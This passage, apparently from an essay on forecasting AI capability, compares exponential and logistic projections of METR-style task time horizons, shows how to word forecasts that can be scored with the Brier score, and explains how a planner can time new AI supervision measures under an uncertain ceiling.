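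Their view makes more sense for noisy data, where the fitted ceiling is often near twice the latest level whatever form the damping takes, so growth can go far past that ceiling if damping starts late. The rule is a good reason to doubt that growth must stop at a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth will pass it.

### Word the forecast so that others can score it

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will "hit the wall", partly because, as Lewis notes, AI capability has no units of equal size. A forecast of a published number avoids this problem. It needs a source, a date, a threshold, a probability, and a rule for what happens if the source changes its method. An example is "There is a 30% chance that METR's best estimate for a public model in November 2027, on tasks comparable to those of November 2026, will be below 200 hours."

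The threshold should fall between the competing predictions. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, exponential growth would reach about 272 hours after a year. Logistic growth would reach 143 hours with a ceiling of 270, and 249 hours with a ceiling of 2,700. A threshold of 200 hours at one year would therefore test the lower ceiling, but measurement error would hide the effect of the higher one. After two years, growth toward the higher ceiling would be at about half the exponential level, so testing that ceiling requires a two-year forecast.

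The Brier score is a simple way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the forecast depends on an assumption, such as unchanged policies, the forecaster should also say how likely that assumption is to hold.

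### Planning without a known ceiling

A planner usually needs to know whether and when growth will reach a level that changes a decision, more than where it will stop. Suppose a company would have to supervise AI models differently once their time horizon reached 167 hours, about a month of work. At the present doubling time, exponential growth from 27 hours would take 9.5 months to get there. A ceiling of 2,700 hours would add about a week, while a ceiling of 270 hours would raise the total to about 14 months. The ceiling therefore matters to this plan only if it is below 167 hours or not far above.

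The choice of measure also matters to the planner. The 33-fold gap Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's own figure equals about 18 months of growth at the present doubling time, and more if the horizon on real work grows more slowly.

Whether to prepare for continued growth depends on the costs. If preparing costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 10%. A planner can estimate that chance well enough to act even when the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Measures that help under every plausible ceiling can go ahead now, while those that help only under a high ceiling can wait for more data if there is time. If new supervision takes a year to set up and a company may need it in 9.5 months, the company can't wait to see whether growth slows.
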